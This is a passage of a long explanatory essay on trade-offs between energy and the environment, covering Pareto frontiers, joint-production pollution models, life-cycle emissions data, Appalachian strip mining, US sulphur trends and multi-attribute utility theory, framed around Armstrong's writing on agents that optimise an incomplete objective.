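Producing one good can also directly help another, as when the hillside forest keeps silt out of a reservoir. Suppose that *C* = √*y* as in the budget-only model, but each unit of forest adds half a unit of energy, so that *E* = √*x* + 0.5*C*.

Now even an agent that cares only about energy has a reason to look after the forest. If it spends all 100 on turbines, it gets 10 units of energy. If it spends 80 on turbines and 20 on trees, it gets 11.2, and the forest reaches 4.5. Below that level there is no trade-off, because more forest means more energy. The frontier begins at 4.5, and each further unit of forest requires giving up some energy.

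Armstrong concluded from a similar case that optimising the wrong objective does less harm when there are many such gains. But these gains protect a good only until they run out. The energy-only agent takes the forest only to 4.5, whereas one that values both goods equally spends 69 on the forest and takes it to 8.3. The energy-only agent also values the forest only for holding soil, so it would replace old woodland with any cheaper plantation that held the soil equally well.

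### Damage that comes all at once

In the strip-mine model, every unit of energy does the same damage. If each unit did more damage than the one before, the frontier would bow outward even further. If the early units did most of the damage, it would bow outward less, and part of it could even curve inward.

Suppose that mining is harmless up to 4 units of energy. Beyond that, silt from the mine kills the fish in a river, which immediately reduces environment by 4 units. Further mining does no more harm because the fish are already dead. Up to the threshold, the frontier follows the old quarter-circle, reaching 4 units of energy and 9.2 of environment. Past it, the frontier follows the same curve shifted down by 4 units.

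An agent that maximises a weighted sum never chooses a point just past the threshold. The weights fix the slope of a straight line, and the agent in effect lowers that line onto the frontier from above until it touches. The line rests on the bulges and passes over the dent. What the agent does depends on how heavily it weights energy relative to the environment:

- If the ratio is below 0.44, it produces fewer than 4 units of energy.
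- Between 0.44 and 1.75, it produces exactly 4 and stops at the threshold.
- Above 1.75, it produces at least 8.7.

No ratio of weights produces 7 units of energy and 3.1 of environment, although that outcome is on the Pareto frontier and some people might like it best. At a ratio of 1.75, a tiny change in the weights moves energy from 4 to 8.7 and environment from 9.2 to 1.0. A commenter on Armstrong's post described this kind of jump in terms of beliefs. Where the frontier bows inward, an agent unsure which objective is right favours extreme policies even when its beliefs are moderate, and rescaling the objectives only moves the tipping point.

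Other objectives can lead to points in the dent. Someone could require 7 units of energy and then get the best environment compatible with that. Armstrong's cautious objective, which maximizes the lowest of the goods, also leads to a point in the dent, with 4.8 units of each. Compared with settling for 4 units of energy, this gains 0.8 units of energy and loses 4.4 units of environment. That is a bad trade for people who could have managed with 4 units of energy, so an objective that can reach the middle is useful only if people want a point there.

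Dents can also form without steps. The frontier dents wherever the damage from each additional unit of energy falls fast enough to outweigh the outward bend from diminishing returns. In the model with a budget of 100, a drop of about 0.1 in damage from one unit to the next is enough near zero energy. Mining could easily meet this condition if the first mine ruins a valley and the second only enlarges the hole.

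### Why burning coal always leaves something behind

The number *a* has been an assumption so far, but there is a physical reason to expect damage when energy comes from fuel. Matter cannot disappear, so whatever goes into production must end up in the product or in a residue that the producer releases into the environment. Economists call this the *materials balance*. Førsund (2021), in *Performance measurement and joint production of intended and unintended outputs*, credits Robert Ayres and Allen Kneese with bringing it into environmental economics in 1969. Metabolism of Cities' *Material flow diagram from 1969* describes a chart from Ayres and Kneese's paper that shows energy conversion producing both useful energy and emissions to air.

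As an equation, with each quantity converted to units of mass,

material inputs = products + residues

Electricity weighs nothing, so all the material in a power station's fuel becomes residue. If a tonne of coal is 70% carbon, 700 kilograms of carbon must leave the plant in some form. If the carbon burns completely, it leaves as about 2.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms from the air.

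The materials balance guarantees a residue but doesn't determine how harmful it is. Førsund counts a residue as pollution only if people would pay to have less of it. A power station can also change the form of its waste. A *scrubber*, for example, uses lime to turn sulphur dioxide in the flue gas into gypsum, which still contains the sulphur but does less harm. So *a* depends on what happens to the waste, even though some waste is inevitable.

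### One production relation or two

Long before the exchange on LessWrong, economists modelled the link between a firm's output and its pollution, and many explained it much as Armstrong did, by budget competition. A firm that cleans up its emissions diverts labour and equipment from production, so less pollution goes with less output. Murty and Russell (2010), in *On modeling pollution-generating technologies*, objected that the link has a more basic cause. Burning more coal produces more electricity and more smoke, even at a firm that cleans up nothing.

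In *Bad Outputs*, Murty and Russell (2017) call the two mechanisms rival and joint production. In *rival production*, a firm divides its inputs between its outputs, as a country divides its factories between guns and butter. In *joint production*, the same inputs serve every output at once. For example, a sheep yields milk, wool and mutton without the farmer assigning part of it to each. With fixed inputs, rival production allows a range of efficient output combinations, while joint production allows only one.

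A coal-fired power station can have both rival and joint products. Its coal contains a fixed amount of carbon, so carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide are rivals: the more carbon becomes one, the less can become the other. Sulphur dioxide is produced jointly with both gases, from the sulphur in the same coal. If the plant has a scrubber, the scrubber and the generator compete for workers and equipment.

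Economists had usually tried to fit all this into a single relation between inputs, output and pollution. The simplest version treats pollution as an ordinary output that a firm can reduce at no cost. Førsund showed in the 1990s that, under that assumption, the best policy would be to produce plenty of goods and no pollution. William Baumol and Wallace Oates had avoided this result in a 1975 textbook by treating pollution as if it were an input, so that a firm allowed to pollute more can produce more.

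This gets the sign of the trade-off between output and pollution right, but it gets the role of coal wrong. Suppose that

electricity = √(coal × smoke)

A firm can then generate 6 units of electricity with 4 of coal and 9 of smoke, or with 9 of coal and 4 of smoke, so burning more coal makes less smoke. Under the formula, a firm with 9 units of coal can also choose how much to emit, from 4 units of smoke with 6 of electricity to 9 units of each. But as Murty and Russell point out, burning a tonne of coal with a given carbon content produces a single minimum amount of smoke. In 2010 they derived another absurd result. If clean-up is added to the relation as one more output, more cleaning goes with more pollution along the frontier.

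A rival school of economists, following Ronald Shephard, assumed that a firm can always cut output and pollution by the same proportion, and can eliminate pollution only by producing nothing. Førsund reports that two leading papers in this tradition had about 900 and 1,000 citations by July 2020. Murty and Russell object that, under this approach, a firm could still use more coal without polluting more. They also doubt that zero pollution requires zero output, because a firm could in principle clean up everything it emits.

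Their own model has two relations, and a firm has to satisfy both of them. One describes what engineers can make from the inputs. The other describes what nature does with the coal:

*f*(coal, other inputs, electricity) ≤ 0  and  smoke ≥ *g*(coal)

The function *g* gives the least smoke that a given quantity of coal can produce, and it rises with that quantity. Suppose electricity = √(coal × machinery) and smoke = coal. The firm can generate 6 units of electricity with 9 units of coal and 4 of machinery, which produces 9 units of smoke, or with 4 of coal and 9 of machinery, which produces 4. The second combination produces less smoke because machinery replaces some of the coal.

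Murty, Russell and Levkoff (2012) published the argument in a journal article, *On modelling pollution-generating technologies*, and tested its consequences on data from electric power plants. They found shortcomings in two popular measures of efficiency when the technology has this two-part form. Murty and Russell explain that a plant can get a perfect score on such a measure even though it is inefficient in producing electricity or in limiting its emissions.

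The strip-mine model has the same structure, with one equation for energy and another for the environment. Eliminating the amounts spent on each good leaves the inequality with the cross term. Murty and Russell derived a similar one-equation summary from their own model. It gives the right sign for the trade-off between output and pollution, but leaves the effect of extra coal ambiguous. Their objection to single relations is therefore consistent with Armstrong's point about the frontier. It shows that a frontier alone is not enough to predict the effect of more coal or more money for power stations.

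The two relations also show that the strip-mine model simplifies by making damage depend on energy. In Murty and Russell's basic example, coal causes both the electricity and the smoke. They describe the link between the two as more correlation than causation. The number *a* is therefore fixed only while the fuel and the equipment stay the same. A planner who treats it as a property of energy in general will miss that switching fuels could partly remove the trade-off between power and clean air.

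### Replies to the two-relation model

The strongest defence of a single relation is that it can suit an economy as a whole. Førsund (1998) accepted that treating pollution as an input is defensible at that scale, but objected that it hides the various ways a firm can change its emissions. This fits the strip-mine model, in which a single inequality is enough for a planner choosing among all feasible combinations, but not for one deciding where to spend extra money.

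In his 2021 article, Førsund too gives goods and residues separate functions, linked by the inputs they share. He argues that a firm with fixed inputs has no trade-off between the two. Economists often estimate a price for pollution from the slope of that trade-off, so if he is right, their estimates describe a choice that such a firm does not have.

Førsund has proposed treating clean-up as a separate profit centre with its own inputs. Murty and Russell reply that in many regulated plants the scrubber is part of the power station and takes workers and equipment from the same pool. They seem to be right, at least for a plant with a fixed budget. An unregulated firm does not scrub because scrubbing reduces its profits, and a model that leaves out this competition for resources cannot explain that.

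Dakpo's *On modeling pollution-generating technologies* discusses the limits of the two-relation approach and proposes another version. One of his concerns, as Murty and Russell describe it, is that the two relations imply opposite improvements for an inefficient firm. In the relation for electricity, the firm improves by using less coal for the same output, but in the relation for smoke, it improves by burning more coal for the same emissions. Murty and Russell answer that coal is scarce, so an efficient firm uses as little as it can without losing output or adding to its emissions. This defines efficiency for the firm as a whole, but they concede that it makes an overall score hard to split into one part for production and another for the environment.

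Researchers agree more about the limits of the materials balance. Murty and Russell accept it as physics but warn against using it to calculate a single firm's emissions, because the result is correct only if every input and residue has been measured. Oxygen from the air, an important input, is hard to account for. Dyckhoff (2023), in *Proper modelling of industrial production systems with unintended outputs*, agrees that models used to compare firms should generally leave the balance implicit. But O'Donnell (2025), in *Accounting for Environmental Variables and Bad Outputs in DEA*, writes that estimates of the frontier are biased when they ignore bad outputs, such as pollution, or the conditions in which firms operate.

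Dyckhoff adds that an unintended output can be welcome, and that whether people want it may depend on how much of it there is. Gypsum from a scrubber can sell at a profit or cost money to get rid of, depending on the local market. Processes meant to remove something harmful, such as burning rubbish, create new residues. In the strip-mine model, *a* is a constant, so its sign is fixed. For a by-product like gypsum, *a* could start negative, as a benefit, and turn positive once nearby builders had all they could use.

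## Energy and the environment in figures

The strip-mine model assumed that each unit of energy destroyed half a unit of environment. Researchers estimate the damage from real power stations separately for each source of electricity and each kind of harm, usually per kilowatt-hour (kWh) or per terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kWh.

### Emissions and deaths

*Carbon Neutrality in the UNECE Region*, a 2022 report by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), compared the main sources of electricity. The table gives its emission ranges as listed in *UNECE's Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity Generation Options*, a summary by the investor Nucleation Capital. The death rates cover accidents and air pollution and come from Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* Emissions are in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts methane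 and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century.

| Source | Greenhouse gases, grams per kWh | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 751–1,095 | 25 |
| Gas (combined cycle) | 403–513 | 3 |
| Hydropower | 6–147 | 1 |
| Solar panels | 8–83 | 0.02 |
| Wind | 7.8–23 | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 5.1–6.4 | 0.03 |

A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat of its gas turbine to drive a second turbine, so it needs less gas than a simpler plant. A newer review, *Toward Low-Carbon Power Systems* (2025), covers a decade of studies and finds wider ranges for several sources, including 330 to 1,400 grams for gas plants of all kinds and 8 to 64 for nuclear power.

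The death rates are less precise than they look in the table. Our World in Data (2026) takes the fossil-fuel rates from a 2007 study and the hydropower rate from a list of accidents since 1965, so a single large dam failure can account for most of the hydropower rate. It also cautions that the fossil-fuel rates are for modern European plants with pollution controls, in a passage quoted in Wikimedia Commons' *2021 Death rates, by energy source*. Plants without these controls presumably cause more deaths per unit of electricity.

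### How a life-cycle figure is built

A *life-cycle* figure adds up all the emissions from an electricity source, from mining to demolition, and divides them by all the electricity the source generates over its lifetime. NLR's *Life Cycle Emissions Factors for Electricity Generation Technologies*, a dataset from a US government laboratory, splits the total into four parts: emissions from building the plant and other one-off work beforehand, from burning fuel, from other parts of running the plant, and from dismantling it.

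Suppose that making, maintaining and dismantling a wind turbine emits 2,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases, and that the turbine generates 160 million kWh over its life. It then emits 12.5 grams per kWh. On a windier hill, where it generates 200 million kWh, it emits 10 grams per kWh. Running a coal plant longer lowers its emissions per kWh much less, because burning the coal generally accounts for more than 80% of its total emissions.

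Citterio, Golinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Carbon intensity of electricity*, compared widely used sources of carbon intensity figures for the European Union and the United States. For emissions from the power station alone, the sources' median values differed by 36% for coal and 116% for gas. For whole life cycles, the spread was 101% to 631%, depending on the technology.

Much of this difference comes from the use of two calculation methods. Process-based studies follow the physical steps of production, but only up to a cutoff. Input-output studies trace spending through the whole economy, so they also count things like the services a gas company buys, but in less technical detail. The median for gas was 490 grams in two well-known process-based collections and 780 in an input-output database. Citterio and colleagues do not treat the higher figure as more accurate.

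A study's boundary can matter as much as its method. The 2025 review reports that the figure for hydropower in Québec rises from about 17 to 34.5 grams when analysts count gases from the flooded land. For natural gas, the main uncertainty is how much methane leaks. Satellite and aircraft measurements suggest that official inventories miss a substantial part of the leakage in some regions.

The gap between coal and wind holds despite these disagreements. According to NLR's *Life Cycle Assessment Harmonization*, applying common assumptions to published studies narrowed the spread of estimates but barely changed the medians. The ranking of low-carbon sources is much less certain because their ranges overlap.

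### Several environments

Our World in Data concludes that there is no trade-off between the safest sources of energy and those that damage the climate least. The table supports this, at least for the choice between fossil fuels and other sources. But people care about more than deaths and greenhouse gases. UNECE also assessed toxicity, radiation, excess nutrients in fresh water, and the use of land, water and materials. It uses the term "impact leakage" for cases where cutting greenhouse gases increases some other pressure on the environment.

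Hydropower's median emissions are 7.6 grams per kWh, among the lowest of any source, according to the 2025 review. But dams destroy habitats and stop fish from migrating, as Chatham House notes. They also flood between 0.23 and 15.64 hectares for each gigawatt-hour (a million kWh) of yearly output, and some small South American plants flood 75 to 175. A study of 35 reservoirs found an average water footprint of 68 cubic metres per gigajoule, or roughly 245 litres per kWh. Saving land can also reduce emissions, though, because reservoirs that flood a lot of land for little power tend to emit the most greenhouse gas.

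Carbon capture at coal plants cuts life-cycle emissions by 60–85%, according to the same review. Capturing the gas takes energy, which lowers a plant's efficiency by about 8 to 12 percentage points. If efficiency falls from 40% to 30%, the plant needs a third more coal to generate the same electricity, so capture reduces harm to the climate but increases the damage mining does to the land above the coal.

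Land use is harder to compare than emissions. Our World in Data notes that rooftop solar panels need far less additional land than panels on the ground. At a site that receives 1,500 kWh of sunlight per square metre a year, a solar farm that covers half its ground with 20%-efficient panels would need about 0.7 hectares to generate one gigawatt-hour a year. For a wind farm, the figure depends on whether it includes the fields between the turbines. Nuclear power needs very little land because a small mass of uranium replaces a much larger mass of coal.

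Fossil fuels still generally do more harm than renewable sources. The *Summary for Policy Makers* from a report by the UN's resource panel estimates that renewable sources, besides emitting less greenhouse gas, do 3 to 10 times less environmental damage of other kinds, though it warns of trade-offs. Any single score for "the environment" requires weighting rivers, forests, climate and so on, and people who disagree about the weights can rank two low-carbon sources in opposite orders.

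### A strip mine in Appalachia

The surface coal mines of Central Appalachia, in the eastern United States, closely resemble the strip mine that Armstrong's reader had in mind. *Mapping the yearly extent of surface coal mining in Central Appalachia* describes the mining process. Companies cut down the forest, blast away the rock beneath it and extract coal seams between 0.25 and 1.5 metres thick. They dump the leftover rock into the valleys, burying headwater streams up to 200 metres deep. The mines cover thousands of square kilometres and are the largest cause of land-use change in the region.

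Seam thickness gives a rough estimate of the forest destroyed per unit of electricity. A hectare of coal one metre thick holds about 13,000 tonnes, and a power station gets around 2.5 megawatt-hours of electricity from each tonne, so a terawatt-hour takes about 30 hectares of forest. It takes 20 hectares if the seams are 1.5 metres thick, and more than 120 if they are 0.25 metres thick. These estimates leave out the buried valleys, which would raise the figures, and hillsides with several seams, which would lower them. Even within one region, generating the same amount of electricity can destroy six times as much forest in one place as in another.

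A dam floods its land once, while a coal plant needs new land every year, so coal seems to need much less land than a dam when the two are compared over a single year. The Itaipu dam, between Brazil and Paraguay, flooded 115,700 hectares, or 1.26 hectares for each gigawatt-hour it generates in a year. Mining enough coal from one-metre seams to match its output would strip about 2,800 hectares a year, so the mined area would exceed the reservoir's after roughly 40 years.

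After a mine closes, most of the mined land turns into grassland and shrubs rather than returning to native forest. *Linking mountaintop removal mining to water quality for imperiled species* adds that mining harms the forest around the pit by fragmenting it, and by compacting the soil and changing its chemistry, which helps non-native plants spread.

Mining also harms streams, partly because rain seeping through the broken rock dissolves salts and carries them downhill. McMillan, Schoenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Macroinvertebrate communities respond to spatial patterns of water quality and habitat*, studied the small animals that live on the beds of mined headwater streams. The communities varied from place to place with water quality and habitat, so distance from a mine alone may be a poor measure of what a stream has lost.

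*Mountaintop removal coal mining impacts on structural and functional indicators* (Burke, Fritz and colleagues, 2023) examined how to measure such losses. Most assessments under the US Clean Water Act use *structural* indicators, such as which species live in a stream. Burke and colleagues also tested *functional* indicators, which track what the stream does, such as processing carbon and nitrogen. A stream could do well on one type and badly on the other, so measuring the health of even a single stream may require more than one variable.

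Regulators who assess each mine separately can underestimate the total harm, because a stream that could absorb runoff from one mine might not survive runoff from five. The number *a* in the strip-mine model therefore depends on what other people have already built in the same valley.

### How American power plants cut their sulphur

The damage per unit of energy also changes over time. Sulphur dioxide harms the lungs and causes acid rain. US power plants emitted 5.17 million tons of it in 2010 and 0.60 million in 2024, a fall of 88%, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025). Electricity generation reached a record high in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026), so emissions per unit of electricity fell by even more.

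Almost all of this sulphur comes from coal, and coal-fired generation fell by roughly two-thirds over the period as gas, wind and solar power replaced it. That alone would have cut sulphur dioxide emissions to about a third of their earlier level. But they fell to less than an eighth, so each remaining unit of coal power must have emitted about a third as much as before. Burning less coal and burning it more cleanly therefore contributed about equally to the fall.

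Scrubbers, which take up part of a plant's budget, account for some of the second effect, the fall in sulphur dioxide per unit of coal power. Utilities also lowered this average by closing dirty plants and buying coal with less sulphur. The most recent decline, between 2023 and 2024, shows both effects on a small scale. EPA reports that coal-fired generation fell by 3% and sulphur dioxide emissions by 7%, so emissions per unit of coal power fell by about 4%.

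More efficient plants also help, but not enough to explain a threefold improvement. According to the 2025 review, older coal plants turn 33–37% of the fuel's energy into electricity, and the best designs turn 42–48%. Going from 35% to 45% saves 22% of the coal for the same amount of electricity. Unlike a scrubber, higher efficiency reduces every harm from coal, including harm from mining.

Moving production abroad cannot explain much either, because the United States generated more electricity at home. Solar panels are a partial exception, because making them causes 70–90% of their life-cycle emissions, often in another country, and EIA counts only US emissions. In 2025, US solar generation rose by 75 TWh. Even at 83 grams per kWh, the top of UNECE's range, the life-cycle emissions of that electricity are about 6 million tonnes. Generating the same amount from coal would have emitted about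 69 million tonnes from combustion alone.

Imports matter more for small countries with many neighbours. Citterio and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that Austria and Slovakia generate much of their own electricity with low emissions, but that counting power imported from countries such as Poland and the Czech Republic increases their footprints.

The trend reversed in 2025. US electricity generation rose by 3% and the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions by 4%, or 58 million tonnes. With the same fuel mix, the extra electricity would have added about 43 million tonnes. The rest came from a dirtier mix, as coal generation rose by 85 TWh and gas generation fell by 64 TWh. E&E News' *Coal is booming. Here's what it means for climate pollution* attributes most of the increase in coal to a cold winter and higher gas prices.

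Sulphur dioxide emissions rose 18%, from about 597,000 tons to 705,000, according to Reilly (2026) in *Air Pollution Spikes as Trump Doubles Down on Coal Power*. Coal-fired generation grew by only 11–13%, so each unit of coal power emitted about 5 or 6% more sulphur dioxide. NRDC, an environmental group suing over presidential exemptions from pollution rules, infers in *Coal Pollution Spikes After Trump's Free Pass to Pollute* and a related statement that owners turned their filters down or off. An EPA spokesperson told E&E News that singling out one year was misleading, given the long decline.

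Another possible explanation is that rising demand, partly from data centres, may have brought dirtier plants back into regular use. National totals are consistent with both explanations, but records from individual plants could distinguish them. Those records would show a rise in emissions per unit of electricity at any plant where the owners turned down the filters. If the dirtier plants merely ran more often, the national average could have risen without any plant getting worse.

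### Along, towards and beyond the frontier

Whether the country avoided the trade-off between energy and the environment depends on how it produced more electricity while emitting less sulphur.

A utility moves *along* the frontier, giving up power for cleaner air, when it buys a scrubber instead of another generator. But a grid that runs an old, dirty plant while a cheaper and cleaner one stands idle is *inside* the frontier, so the operator can swap them and get more of both goods for the same money. Technology can also *shift* the frontier. When solar panels become cheaper, the same budget can buy combinations of power and clean air that it couldn't before.

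The US record can't be explained by a simple move along a fixed frontier, because both goods improved. Someone may still have made a sacrifice, since the money spent on scrubbers could have bought something else, and gains from cheaper gas and solar power may have hidden that loss. The budget may also have grown, which would move the frontier outward without any new technology. If NRDC is right about 2025, plant owners moved along a frontier between clean air and money, giving up cleaner air to save money.

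After the frontier shifts, people may take much of the gain as extra energy. Australian studies in the 2025 review found that electricity use rose by 15% after households installed solar panels. This can also happen in the strip-mine model. If cleaner mining halves the damage per unit of energy, the agent that maximises *E* + *C* raises energy from 4.5 to 6.0, and the environment falls from 6.7 to 6.5. The agent could instead have kept energy at 4.5 and raised the environment to 7.8.

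### Counting links between goals

Energy affects much more than the environment. The United Nations has 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, divided into 169 targets, and the seventh goal is affordable, reliable, sustainable and modern energy for all. *Mapping synergies and trade-offs between energy and the Sustainable Development Goals*, by Fuso Nerini and colleagues, examines whether each target requires changes to energy systems and whether published research links it to the energy goal. A link is a synergy if pursuing one helps the other, and a trade-off if pursuing one hinders the other.

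"Mapping synergies and trade-offs between energy and the Sustainable Development Goals" (2018) identified 113 targets that required changes to energy systems. It also found evidence linking 143 targets to efforts to achieve the energy goal, with 143 synergies and 65 trade-offs, so many targets had both. For example, a dam can supply electricity to a water-treatment plant but harm the river.

A count gives a slight effect on one river the same weight as a large effect on the climate, so it can't show that the benefits of pursuing the energy goal are about twice the harms. The count also depends on how the UN happened to divide its goals into targets, and on which links researchers have chosen to study. KTH, a Swedish university, describes the work in its 2017 summary as a "formative attempt" that is not meant to give definitive answers.

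In *Toward an Understanding of Synergies and Trade-Offs Between Water, Energy, and Food*, Fader, Cranmer and colleagues compared the targets for those three goals in pairs and calculated a total interaction for each, which distinguishes stronger links from weaker ones. *From Goals to Joules* proposes a quantitative approach for national planning, partly because countries will prioritize different targets depending on their needs and resources.

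Even the size of a single trade-off can be uncertain. Power stations and farms compete for land, and UC Davis' *What Are the Land-Use Intensities of Different Energy Sources?* discusses several scenarios for cutting emissions in which electricity takes up another 30 to 80 million hectares and new cropland takes up 160 to 320 million. Counting the space around the installations raises the range for electricity to 80 to 800 million hectares. However, farmers can grow crops between wind turbines, so using much of this land for electricity may not reduce the food supply.

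## When the worth of one good depends on the level of another

Emissions and lost forest are measures of the damage that producing energy does to the environment. How much people mind that damage can depend on how much energy and environmental quality they already have. People in a village without electricity might accept a strip mine that people in a city with plenty of power would refuse, although the mine would destroy the same forest in either case.

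### Four ways to combine two goods

Suppose one plan gives 9 units of energy and 1 of environment, and another gives 5 of each. Whether the plans are equally good depends on how true utility combines the two goods. The table compares four possibilities. Its fourth column shows the rate at which a person with 9 units of energy and 1 of environment would give up energy for a small gain in environment.

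| Utility | 9 and 1 | 5 and 5 | Energy given up per unit of environment | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 5 | 1 | infinite |
| Geometric mean | 3 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 5 | 81 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | unlimited | 0 |

The geometric mean is the square root of the product, √(9 × 1) = 3. The harmonic mean, which a single low number pulls down further, is 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. The average is the only one of the four that makes the plans equal, and the only one under which the worth of one good doesn't depend on the other. Raising the environment from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to the average however much energy there is. It adds 1.24 to the geometric mean when there are 9 units of energy, but only 0.41 when there is 1.

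The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how readily people accept one good in place of another. If the rate at which they can exchange the goods changes by 1%, the ratio of the goods they want changes by σ%. With equal weights, one formula covers the whole series:

*U* = (½*E*ʳ + ½*C*ʳ)^(1/*r*)  where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

The formula gives the average when *r* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *r* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *r* approaches 0, and the minimum as *r* approaches −∞. The exchange rate in the fourth column is (*E*/*C*)^(1/σ), so a lower elasticity makes the scarce good more valuable relative to the other.

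Under this formula, plenty of one good can make up for the complete absence of the other only if the elasticity σ is above 1. With 10 units of energy and 0 of environment, the average is still 5, but the other three measures are 0.

### Keeney and Raiffa's product term

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* uses another formula, which adds a product to the weighted sum:

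*u*(*E*, *C*) = *k*ₑ*u*ₑ(*E*) + *k*꜀*u*꜀(*C*) + (1 − *k*ₑ − *k*꜀)*u*ₑ(*E*)*u*꜀(*C*)

Here *u*ₑ and *u*꜀ rate each good separately, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and *k*ₑ and *k*꜀ are weights. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for energy and 0.2 for the environment, so the product term has a weight of 0.5. Improving the environment from its worst level to its best then adds 0.2 to utility if energy is at its worst and 0.7 if energy is at its best. If the two weights add to more than 1, the product term is negative, and having more of one good makes the other less important.

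The formula holds if the goods are *mutually utility independent*. A person's choices between gambles on energy must not depend on the fixed level of environmental quality, and their choices between gambles on environmental quality must not depend on the fixed level of energy. For example, someone who prefers a sure, moderate power supply to a coin toss between blackout and plentiful power must do so whether the nearby river is clean or filthy. How much they gain from better power may still depend on how clean the river is.

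The product term is zero only under a stronger condition, *additive independence*, which a pair of coin tosses can test. One toss gives the best of both goods or the worst of both. The other gives the best energy with the worst environment, or the reverse. In both tosses, each good has an even chance of being at its best, so a person whose utility is a plain weighted sum is indifferent between them. With weights of 0.3 and 0.2 and a product term, however, the first toss has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.25.

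Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, started with the narrower idea that a person's aversion to risk in one good does not depend on the level of another, and generalised it to utility independence. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derives general formulas from utility independence, with the additive formula as a special case. Panchal teaches engineers the same conditions and the resulting formulas in his lecture slides, *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*.

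The number of possible product terms grows quickly as goods are added. Six goods have 57 possible products of two or more, and the 1,005 variables in Armstrong's 2018 model have more than 500,000 pairs. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives conditions under which utility must be either a sum or a multiplicative form. The multiplicative form has a single interaction constant, which follows from the weights. There are as many conditions as goods, and each concerns only a trade-off between two goods or a gamble on one, so decision-makers can check them. The paper sketches an application to Mexico City's airport with six attributes.

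A sum can rank outcomes correctly when they are certain and still rank gambles wrongly. Log *E* + log *C* puts every state in the same order as the geometric mean does. Suppose one coin toss gives either 9 of both goods or 1 of both, and another gives either 9 of *E* and 1 of *C* or 1 of *E* and 9 of *C*. The sum of logarithms has the same average for both tosses, but the geometric mean averages 5 for the first and 3 for the second. An agent that is unsure how a mine will affect a landscape therefore needs to know how people rank gambles over landscapes as well as how they rank the landscapes themselves.

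### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

Philosophers questioned adding up the values of parts long before decision analysts did. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, warned against assuming that a whole is worth the sum of its parts, and used the word *organic* for wholes that are not. He thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and that mere consciousness does not always add much, but that being conscious of something beautiful has great value. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, lists further examples, including an ugly patch of colour that makes a painting more beautiful, and a life that is better than another with the same total value across its days because its days improve.

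Moore denied that the parts become more valuable when they are combined. On his view, a forest is worth no more in itself beside a lit town than beside a dark one, although the forest and the light together may be worth far more than the sum of their separate values. Heathwood contrasts this with Kant's view that happiness is good in itself only when a person of good will has it. Moore places the extra value in the whole and Kant in the part, but an agent choosing between whole states would act the same way on either account, as long as it ranks the states in the same order under both.

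Moore also distinguished the parts of a valuable whole from the means of producing it. A means can vanish without any loss of value if people can get the same result another way, but a part cannot, because it belongs to the thing that has value. For someone who wants light and woodland, coal is a means to the light, while the forest is part of what they value. Direct effects concern causes and organic unities concern value, and either can exist without the other.

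Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised a common way of arguing about ethics. His targets included an argument by James Rachels that compares two cases. In one, a man drowns his young cousin. In the other, a man who planned to do the same finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels judged the two men equally bad and inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan objected that this inference assumes that a factor which matters at all must make a difference in every pair of otherwise identical cases. That in turn assumes that the factors combine by addition.

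If utility is the minimum of energy and environment, 3 more units of environment raise utility from 1 to 4 when there are 9 units of energy and 1 of environment, but add nothing when there are 5 of each. Someone who looked only at the second case might wrongly conclude that the environment doesn't matter.

In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the view that the value of a state is the sum of the values of its components. He likes cycling and he likes music, but not both at once, because then he can't concentrate on either. He thinks this shows that he also values concentration, and that the sum is correct once concentration is included as a component. Kant's view of happiness likewise involves a further value, that people should get what they deserve. Schwarz regards *separability* as the underlying requirement, meaning that if exchanging one component for another improves one state, the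 same exchange must improve every other state. If it doesn't, he thinks the components have been listed incorrectly.

A commenter pointed out that the step from separability to addition also requires the available values to lie close enough together. If the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than that of undeserving people, the values might fall into two separate groups, with no exchange that matched a value in between. Schwarz had already acknowledged that technical assumptions like this one can fail, but doubted that this was a serious constraint.

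*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* also casts doubt on Moore's principle, mainly using Schadenfreude, or pleasure at someone else's misfortune. One strategy Heathwood describes for such cases is to deny that a bare state of pleasure has value. Only pleasure *at something* would have value, so there would be no good part to include in the sum.

Schwarz's defence works formally, because he allows the entire state to count as the only component if all else fails, and then no ranking of states conflicts with addition. But this gives little help to an agent that has only energy and environment on its list and adds them up. If people's true utility is the minimum of the two, the agent will choose badly until someone tells it about a third "good", having enough of both.

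### Protecting the lowest variable

With its budget of 1,000, the cautious agent in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* maximises the expected value of the lowest of the 105 variables that people care about, of which it can identify only five. Raising one variable above the others gains nothing under a minimum. With no stiff variables, the agent therefore gives all 1,005 the same level *v*, where 1,005*v*² = 1,000, so each stands at about 1.0. If *s* of them are stiff, at forty times the cost, and the agent protects them all, then

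(1,005 − *s*)*v*² + 40*sv*² = 1,000

The common level is 0.62 with 40 stiff variables and 0.45 with 99. The 40 stiff variables take up 624 of the 1,000 units, although people care about only four of them on average. The agent still can't ignore them, because the chance that people care about none of the 40 is only 1.4%.

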